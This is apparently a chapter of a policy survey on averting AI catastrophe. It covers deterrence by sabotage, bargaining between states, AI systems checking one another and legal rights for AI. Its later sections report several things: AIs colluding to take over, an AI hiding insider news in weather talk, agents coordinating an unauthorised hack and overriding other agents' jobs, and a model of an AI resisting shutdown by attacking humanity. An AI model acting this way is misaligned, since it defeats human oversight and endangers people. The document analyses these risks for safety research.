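The replies about anonymity and retaliation are convincing, because MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But acting in advance makes mistakes more likely. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed cold because each side could strike back after any attack, so neither had to act on an uncertain warning. Under MAIM, a government that waits for certainty may act too late. Mazarr and two colleagues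 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The red line is also hard to enforce, because a company that automates a little more of its research each month never takes a single step that seems to justify a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the world is arguably already in the early stages of this process, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI.

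Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a severe enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how severe it would have to be. But unlike a national blackout, the automation of research is not sudden or obvious. The same policy also counts against MAIM, because it might deter China from hacking an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney raise this possibility, citing the American nuclear posture of 2018.

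MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also points out that states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Rivals could detect this more easily, but people would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, as they would under a ban.

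### What sabotage can't destroy

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that gives in loses its project, which is about as much as it would lose if it carried on and its rivals sabotaged the project.

Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage works with probability s, the builder's expected gain is 100(1 − s) − 1, so it will try unless s is above 0.99. If rivals also impose a loss of 50 whenever their sabotage works, the expected gain falls to 100(1 − s) − 50s − 1, and an s above 0.66 is enough to deter the builder. The later steps, which threaten targets unrelated to AI, matter so much because they add this punishment. But MIRI notes that threats to punish a rival are usually more likely to escalate than measures that make its plan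 fail.

Sabotage would probably delay a project more than stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. If rivals attacked every four weeks and destroyed three weeks of work each time, a one-year project would take four years. Physical damage may also be limited. The Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a project's chips, a nine-month training run would take about ten months. In war games that MIRI's David Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

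Missiles can destroy chips but not researchers' knowledge of better algorithms, and a state can store copies of a finished model in many places. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently. They add that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable. The falling cost of AI, which threatens to undermine a ban, would also make projects easier to hide from saboteurs.

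Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a builder towards safer ones. The builder would also have to divert money from research to defence. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United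 States to escalate. His estimate is also only for a delay, which is much easier to achieve than a lasting balance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves say that the stand-off "is not meant to persist for decades".

### The temptation to strike first

A state racing to superintelligence faces what Rendall and colleagues call a triple risk: it may lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. The danger of war is greatest shortly before somebody succeeds. A state that loses an ordinary arms race can hope to catch up later, but one that expects permanent defeat has little to gain by waiting. States have considered preventive attacks over smaller threats. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

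Uncertainty makes war more likely. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles. Both sides might go to war expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its military computers. Governments might also hand nuclear launch decisions to AI to save time. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a government even more. Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, adds to the danger because the two leading AI powers already disagree about its status.

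Whether a frightened state attacks depends partly on whether it can afford to wait. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it values the present at 0, war at −6 and life under its rival's AI at −10. A failed attack brings both war and domination, worth −16. The state thinks that the rival's project has a 75 percent chance of succeeding, and that an attack now would work 90 percent of the time. Attacking is worth

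0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−16) = −7.

Never attacking is worth −7.5. But suppose the state could wait a year, find out whether the project was going to succeed, and attack then with the same chance of stopping it. Waiting would be worth 0.75 × (−7) = −5.25, so the state would wait.

Now suppose the rival is moving its computers underground, so that in a year an attack would work only half the time. Attacking then would be worth −11, which is worse than submitting. That lowers the value of waiting to −7.5, so the state attacks now. If the computers had been underground from the start, it would never have attacked.

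Fortifying a project can therefore provoke war while the work is under way and prevent it afterwards, which helps explain why the two camps give opposite advice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep projects vulnerable so that nobody feels time is running out. Mazarr wants countries to disperse and fortify their AI, stay level with one another and promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that the United States could avoid an all-out race.

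Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No side would then gain complete dominance all at once, and countries would have time to build their defences. He accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack.

Even without a war, rival projects add to the risk of losing control. If each project has an independent 10 percent chance of producing an AI that escapes and takes over, the total risk is 19 percent with two projects and 41 percent with five. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would have accepted at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that governments racing one another would accept a risk of 10 percent or more.

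Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence so far that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could help start one.

### A bargain before anyone wins

Rivals might do better to agree in advance on how to divide the future. In the bargain mentioned earlier from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a state takes a guaranteed 20 percent of the future instead of a 20 percent chance of all of it.

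Suppose the leading state has an 80 percent chance of beating a weaker state in a winner-takes-all contest. Each state values its share of resources at the square root of that share, so the first tenth matters far more than the last. Both states then do better with a guaranteed 80/20 split than with the contest. A guaranteed 20 percent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to the weaker state, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. For the leader, a guaranteed 80 percent is worth about 0.89, and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.8.

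More generally, if the leader's chance of winning is p, it will accept any share above p², and the weaker state will accept any share above (1 − p)². The amount left for them to bargain over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the weaker state accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
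| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The room for a deal disappears as the winner becomes clear. A deal is also harder if the parties value resources strictly in proportion to their quantity, for example because each wants to create as many flourishing worlds as possible. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth the same as a 20 percent chance of everything, and the only gain from a deal is avoiding the damage a race would do. If a race had a 15 percent chance of destroying everything, the leader would accept as little as 68 percent and the weaker state as little as 17 percent, leaving 15 percent to bargain over.

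Once one side wins the race, the loser can no longer threaten to resume it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage. He suggests one possibility: building the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create another AI without the same rule. China would need to inspect the training closely enough to believe that the AI would behave this way. The AI would also have to resist its own makers if they tried to remove the rule, whereas OpenAI, for example, wants its models to accept correction.

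The loser might also keep some way of hurting the winner. Suppose the winner in the 80–20 bargain considers seizing the remaining 20 percent. Success would raise the value of its holdings from 0.89 to 1, but with probability d, surviving nuclear missiles would devastate it, an outcome worth −10. The expected value of seizure is therefore 1 − 11d, which exceeds 0.89 only if d is below about 1 percent. Even a badly damaged arsenal could thus enforce the bargain for a time. But the winner's superintelligence would keep looking for ways to destroy the last few missiles, and the bargain would fail if it found one.

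### Several sovereigns and shared chips

A more ambitious proposal would extend MAIM by having states put most of the world's advanced chips under an international organisation. The organisation would track chips from the factory, gather them at a few remote sites and supervise the development of advanced AI there. It would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority. As trust grew, member states would get back more of the computing power to run approved systems, with quotas based partly on population and need.

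The members would remain sovereign and could stop the organisation. A vote by perhaps 30 percent of them would be enough to switch off its chips, and a state with enough military power could bomb the sites as a last resort. At that threshold, any 15 of 50 members could shut down a dangerous project, so protecting it would take the support of at least 36.

This would solve some of MAIM's problems. States would know where to look, and would have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly using a data centre to seek supremacy. They could also pause together if alignment proved difficult. But if a minority of members could shut down the chips, they could blackmail the others, especially once members' economies depended on the chips. A country that hosted a large site might also seize it and disable the switches. Bombing the site is meant to be the final safeguard, but it would work only until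 the AI there could stop the bombs.

The leading states would also have to give up their lead to join. They might do so if they feared a race enough, but the United States and China are not currently discussing anything close to shared control of chips.

### Whether a balance lasts

A balance of power can end without anyone planning to end it. Suppose two powers each start with half the world's strength. Every year, one percentage point shifts at random to one power or the other, and a power that reaches 75 percent conquers its rival. On average, the balance lasts 625 years. If faster technological change raises the yearly shift to five points, the average falls to 25 years.

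The balance lasts longer if the weaker power tends to catch up. With five-point shifts, the balance lasts an average of about 54 years if the weaker power regains ground in 60 percent of the years when it is behind, and about 900 years if it does so in 80 percent of them.

Theft could have this effect. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A reply beneath their essay counts such theft as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM shouldn't seek the highest level of security for AI projects. But a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips to run it on, and an intelligence recursion could let a small lead grow faster than spies could close it. A leader that pulled away could conquer its rivals or dictate terms to them.

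The other likely ending is a merger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the stand-off will give way to a slow, jointly supervised intelligence recursion, with the benefits shared by agreement. If the resulting superintelligence served all its sponsors and could stop any of them from breaking away, it would be close to a singleton. Strong defences could instead let separate powers coexist, but they would first have to survive the decades when leads change fastest.

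The nuclear peace is the nearest precedent, and it has lasted only since the mid-twentieth century. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail eventually.

A lasting balance might also preserve some bad governments. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would keep the present distribution of power in place and rule out using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. People living under a dictator with his own superintelligence would have little hope of help from abroad, though they would be safe from foreign conquest.

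## AI systems that check one another

Human societies don't need everyone to be honest, because courts, competitors and police restrain many of the people who aren't. Some researchers hope that a large population of AI systems with many different owners could restrain its members in a similar way, so that nobody would have to align any single AI perfectly. States might still deter one another, but most of the checking would happen within each economy, between AI systems that trade with, audit and investigate one another.

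Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* draws on political history to argue for AI systems that check one another. It describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because people and institutions together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. It proposes adding AI systems to this arrangement instead of putting one of them in charge. Its model is the US Constitution, which gives each official only the power the job requires and sets institutions against one another. This slows government but makes tyranny less likely.

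In this account, AI systems could have many different goals as long as they pursued them through voluntary cooperation, so nobody would have to choose one set of values for a sovereign AI. A system that controlled only a small part of the world would have a reason to uphold the rules, because it would gain from what everyone else produced. But it would lose that incentive if it grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger, because it could then take what it used to buy. The Constitution also restrains officials who have roughly similar abilities and cannot copy themselves, as AI systems could.

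### Making collusion difficult

The checks would fail if the systems colluded, which means secretly cooperating with those they were supposed to restrain. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates an argument from his 2019 report that designers can prevent this. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
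| The plot survives if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know these facts | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

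Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours conditions that make collusion harder. A company that wants a good design can ask several AIs for competing proposals and others to find faults in them, and any one of the critics might expose a trick. It can also use a fixed model that forgets each job when it finishes. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, rivals could keep an agreement because they expected later rounds. Conspiring AIs would also need later rounds, and a system without memory between jobs has none.

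In a full version of his design, AIs would compete to propose and criticise plans, and humans would choose among them. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in stages while other systems monitored them and reported to people.

Drexler's argument shows at most that people could build such a system, and commercial pressure may lead them to build something else. Coding tools already come with teams of agents that share a task list and message one another (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, *Worse Together*, 2026). AIs may also get around limits on communication. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but let it discuss the weather. When they asked it for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the warning.

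### When the checkers share a flaw

Checks can also fail when no system intends any harm. Suppose that five AIs examine each dangerous plan, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the danger. The chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that a shared flaw disables all five in 5 percent of cases. The total failure rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05, or about one in 20.

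Adding more AI checkers with the same flaw would not help, just as extra copies of a founding record don't protect it from a fault that corrupts every copy.

Testing the checkers one at a time could hide the problem. Each checker would fail 14.5 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). A tester who assumed these failures were independent would expect all five to fail together about once in 16,000 cases, but the true rate would be nearly 800 times higher.

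A checker without the flaw helps far more than another copy. If one of the five avoids the shared flaw and independently misses 10 percent of dangerous plans, the share that all five miss falls to about 0.5 percent. The chance of having stopped every dangerous plan then drops below half after 139 such plans, compared with 14 for the original five.

These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect AI systems to share flaws. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can learn the same mistakes. The companies also use similar training methods, and if a common method rewards answers that merely look right to human graders, many companies' models may learn to produce convincing errors and to accept them from other models. Many AI products also run on the same model, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest.

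Having more companies may not solve this, as Abram Demski argues in a reply to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an online discussion of an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Demski says even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train AI with similar methods and data. He adds that one AI's output can end up in another's training data and make the second act like the first.

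Varying what the systems see can make their choices less alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose which service to send their requests to. In some groups every agent got the same random number, and in others the agents got different numbers. The groups with different numbers completed more requests, even with two models whose agents chose each service about equally often under both conditions. The experiment was about sharing resources, but it suggests that designers should give checkers different evidence. This won't help with a flaw that appears whatever evidence the checkers see.

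### Whether AIs would make a deal without humans

A more serious worry is that very intelligent systems would see one another as better partners than humans. Finnveden argues in the same discussion that AIs with entirely different development histories might all turn out misaligned. They could then overthrow humanity together and divide the world among themselves, even if they wanted different things, because each might prefer a share to continued human control.

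Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks why they wouldn't deal with humans instead. Only one of them has to report the plot, and people could offer a reward for doing so. Suppose that n AIs plan to divide the world equally, that the plot fails if anyone reports it, and that each AI thinks every other will stay silent with probability p. Joining the plot is then worth

p^(n − 1) / n

of the world's resources. Humans would have to offer more than that:

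| AIs in the plot | If each trusts every other 90 percent | If each is certain of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 5% |

Larger plots are easier to break up, as Drexler's list would suggest, and easier still if the conspirators doubt one another. AIs might remove that doubt by inspecting one another's code. Foresight Institute cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents that can do this might cooperate where people would expect betrayal. It warns that AIs could use this ability to make binding commitments and so cooperate better than humans can.

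The offer also has to be believable. If an AI thinks people are only 50 percent likely to keep their promise, they have to promise twice as much. Finnveden doubts that humans would credibly offer a large share of all future resources. Davidson replies that a small share might satisfy an AI that values each additional amount less than the last. He also thinks humans have an advantage in making promises, because they can use courts that they intend to preserve. Conspirators who plan to break the law have less reason to trust one another, and revolutionaries often turn on their allies after they win. Finnveden expects the AIs to solve this trust problem by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

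Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks that humans can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce its promises or check whether it meant to keep them. If they asked it for tools to check, it could rig them. This objection is strong if every capable AI is misaligned, but weaker if even one is trustworthy, since that one would report a plot by the others without a reward. If each of five AIs has an independent 30 percent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that at least one is trustworthy is 83 percent. If their makers all use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is only 30 percent.

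People would still have to believe the honest AI. Four conspirators could accuse it of lying, and Finnveden expects that humans would eventually be unable to judge such disputes. Much weaker systems have already cooperated without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

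### How teams of AI agents behave

Experiments with ordinary working teams show that AIs can also fail as checkers through neglect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same Claude model. In two programming tasks, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight others.

One of the tasks was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Both goals together were impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, and even with no false alarms the average cost would be

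(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sick patients than a single agent did, a difference of 59 percentage points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points below a single agent, while the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. A team's good behaviour on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

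Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried specialist reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the sepsis task, the main cause seemed to be that agents treated safety as somebody else's job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. The explanation was less convincing for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

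The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect. But a safety lead with so much authority would be the most dangerous member of the team if it were misaligned, so a larger system would need to check the lead too.

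Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited budget for running jobs. Teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active members on average, about 1.6 compared with 2.6. If checkers behaved the same way, adding more of them could reduce the amount of checking.

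In the same setting, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced better results for the group, so an AI that seizes control from others may look helpful to anyone who measures only total output.

Rules built into the shared software worked better than written instructions in another setting, where personal AI assistants arranged group orders and bookings. Written rules against overriding other agents improved the results but didn't stop the overrides. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 runs with software that prevented an agent from completing an order before reading its messages. In 73 percent of these reruns, the agent honoured the request it had previously ignored, compared with 46 percent when the runs were repeated without the change.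 This supports Foresight Institute's preference for a fixed framework over trust in each participant's goals. In a clinic setting, however, better instructions alone enabled teams to outperform the single agent, so the best remedy depends on the task.

Both studies put agents in artificial situations, and no agent had the task of catching a system that was trying to escape control. The studies are better evidence about neglect and poor coordination than about deliberate collusion.

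### Defence that keeps up with attack

Even honest and attentive checkers need enough power to stop a rogue. Suppose that every dollar spent on attack takes k dollars of defence to stop. A rogue that controls a share x of the world's resources can defeat everyone else if

kx > 1 − x, or x > 1/(k + 1).

If stopping an attack takes the same resources as mounting it, a rogue AI needs more than half of the world's resources to succeed. If stopping it takes nine times as much, the threshold falls to a tenth, and at 99 times as much, it falls to 1 percent. Wide ownership of AI therefore makes the world safer when defence is easy, but could make it more dangerous when attack is easy, because more owners could do enormous damage.

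In *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies this to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. If each carrier would otherwise infect 15 people, each would infect about 0.8 with all three measures, and the disease would die out. Without the warnings,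 each would infect 2.5, and the disease would keep spreading.

Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. If developers have bug-finding AI as good as the attackers', they can remove the flaws in critical software before releasing it. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that he expects AI to help with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. To protect people from manipulation, he would give each person a loyal AI that analyses what more powerful systems tell them.

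He doesn't expect these defences to be perfect, and says that a high chance of an attack even partly failing might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. But the defences would work only if local authorities ran their own security, if the leading AI couldn't hack them all at once, and if it couldn't persuade people that they didn't need to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, thinks the defenders' AI might be too far behind. By the estimate given earlier, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having about 5.5 times as much training computation. If this translated directly into fighting strength, k would be 5.5, and the leader could defeat everyone else with just over 15 percent of the world's resources. Davidson is less worried about such a lead, because the factories and other infrastructure needed for a takeover would take years to build.

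The leading AI might also build the defences. Demski points out that it could fail to produce the most important defence, or produce a poor version. Davidson suggests separately asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's, so that an important omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that experts disagree so much about priorities that an AI could neglect the crucial project without arousing suspicion.

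Somebody also has to pay for defences before an attack. Buterin would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He accepts that slower AI progress would be safer, because it would leave more time to install defences.

### Who sets the rules

Even if the defences hold and no AI can seize power, the systems could still enforce rules that fail to protect humans. The US Constitution's checks and balances coexisted with legal slavery for more than 70 years, because a balance between powerful parties does little for people who have no power. AI systems might protect one another's property and contracts while humans lost the land and energy they needed.

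Humans would therefore have to keep the power to change the rules, and be able to use it. In Drexler's design, they choose among plans that AI systems write, with AI advice about the drawbacks. If the proposers and the critics share a blind spot, there may be no good plan to choose. People could protect themselves by keeping some advisers with different training and by sometimes asking human experts to write a proposal.

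Everyone would also have to pay for the checks, because companies that dropped their critics and auditors could outgrow more careful rivals. Preventing this takes rules that bind every major company and country, and enough power to enforce them. If those rules could stop any challenger anywhere, the separate systems would together come close to Bostrom's singleton, with a body of law at the top instead of a ruler.

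## Legal rights for AI and trade between humans and AI

A shared body of law could also cover dealings between AI systems and humans. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can sell, retrain or delete it at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems with roughly human ability or greater should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

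They accept that a ban on building dangerous AI might be wise if it were feasible. They consider a world where no ban has worked and somebody has built capable AI whose goals differ from human goals.

### Why each side would attack

Suppose an AI shares 40 percent of the goals of the company that owns it. The company has a reason to shut it down if it could replace it with a system that shares 80 percent. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals after a shutdown. If the AI fights the company, police and soldiers will take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to disable humanity as a whole. Each side also wants any attack it makes to be final, since an opponent that survives could recover and strike back.

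In a draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with a third of what peace would have given it.

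The order of the payoffs, which matters more than their size, follows from assuming that the winner gets the resources the loser would have used, that attackers have an advantage over defenders, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack. The model covers only moderately powerful AI, which might defeat humanity but would take a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, including one in which each side would keep the peace if it trusted the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

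Threatening to punish a violent AI wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

A law could stop owners from deleting an AI or rewriting its goals, but still let them make it work full time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if humans then exploit the AI and it obeys, humans get a payoff of 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side gains by changing course. This avoids war, but only while humans keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone out of kindness, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

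The peace also depends on the size of the payoffs. Let T be what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and x the amount that the law transfers from humans to the AI. The AI will obey only if x is above 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if T − x is above 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if T is above 4,000, so if T is 4,000 or less, no right of this kind can keep the peace.

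Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because whatever it gives the AI comes from what they have. The temptation grows if they expect the AI to become stronger, since they may prefer to fight while they can still win.

### How trade could make peace pay

A contract can leave both parties better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller values them at 1. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. Without a court, neither would risk the deal, because the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, or the seller could take the money and refuse to deliver. A court can remove the temptation to cheat by making whoever breaks the contract pay for it.

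Humans and AI couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a successful breach would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have from attacking, and it can go on trading.

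The AI would need property rights too, or someone could confiscate its earnings. It would also need the right to sue for damage, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with Portugal, because they couldn't recover debts from people the Inquisition had imprisoned. The example shows that insecure property can harm a country, but also that those in power may destroy valuable trade when they want something else more.

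Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies of wars generally find that countries with closer economic ties fight less. But all these cases involve people of similar abilities who couldn't easily do without one another, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that could copy itself to replace its trading partners.

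### Patience and trust

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that both sides value a distant deal as much as one today. If they discount the future enough, no number of deals is sufficient, though Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally only mean that more deals were necessary. If a party gives the next deal a weight of w relative to the present one, as in the earlier repeated game, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − w). This exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a party that discounted the future by more than about 20 percent a year would rather attack. With one deal a week, the limit would be about 3 percent a year.

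Both sides also have to expect trade to continue indefinitely. Suppose they know that humans will have nothing left to sell after a certain date. Once fewer than 1,667 deals remain, a surprise attack is worth more than all the remaining trade. Each side would want to strike just before the other did, and then earlier still, until there was no point at which peace would hold. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

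Even endless trade doesn't guarantee peace, because neither side wants to be the only one that didn't attack. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side is peaceful. Trading is worth pV, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better if

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade | Confidence needed that the other side is peaceful |
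|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early would build this confidence. If humans granted rights while AI was still too weak to threaten anyone, they would give up profits they could have kept, which would show convincingly that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein add that an early grant is fairly safe because people would unite to override the rights after a frightening attack. But an AI can rely less on rights that are easier to override.

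### The cost of keeping people alive

Peace through trade requires humans to have something AI would buy. They could sell land and materials at first, but after that they would have only their labor to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AI will eventually do every job more efficiently than people. They argue that it might still hire people for jobs in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less by doing those jobs than AI would.

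A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant takes an hour but charges $300, so she hires the accountant even though she could do the work faster. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might be better than any human at repairing its servers, but every chip it uses to control a repair robot is one it can't use to search for primes. It might give humans something in exchange for the repairs, perhaps a vaccine formula that it can discover with little computation. A more capable AI would lose more by doing the repairs itself, so people's wages might even rise.

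The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading, but it assumes that both continue to exist. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that sustain the person are worth 50 a day. The AI would gain 40 a day by taking the land and energy and giving up the work. If taking them cost 10,000 in weapons and damage, the AI would recover the cost in 250 days. Even without violence, the person couldn't live on wages, because AIs would pay at most 10 a day for the work but 50 for the land and energy the person needs. Someone who owned the land could live on the rent, but would then depend on AIs respecting property rights, not on AIs needing human work.

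Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger, saying that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They reply that AI might instead be short of something humans don't need, such as specialised chips, and that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. This is possible, but chips also need energy and space, so an AI with endless uses for chips would keep building them until land or energy became scarce again.

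AI can also make more workers by copying itself, so it would pay a human no more for a job than another copy would cost. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, the most an AI would pay for a job would fall from $200 to about 20 cents in five years, unless demand for chips drove their price up enough to compensate.

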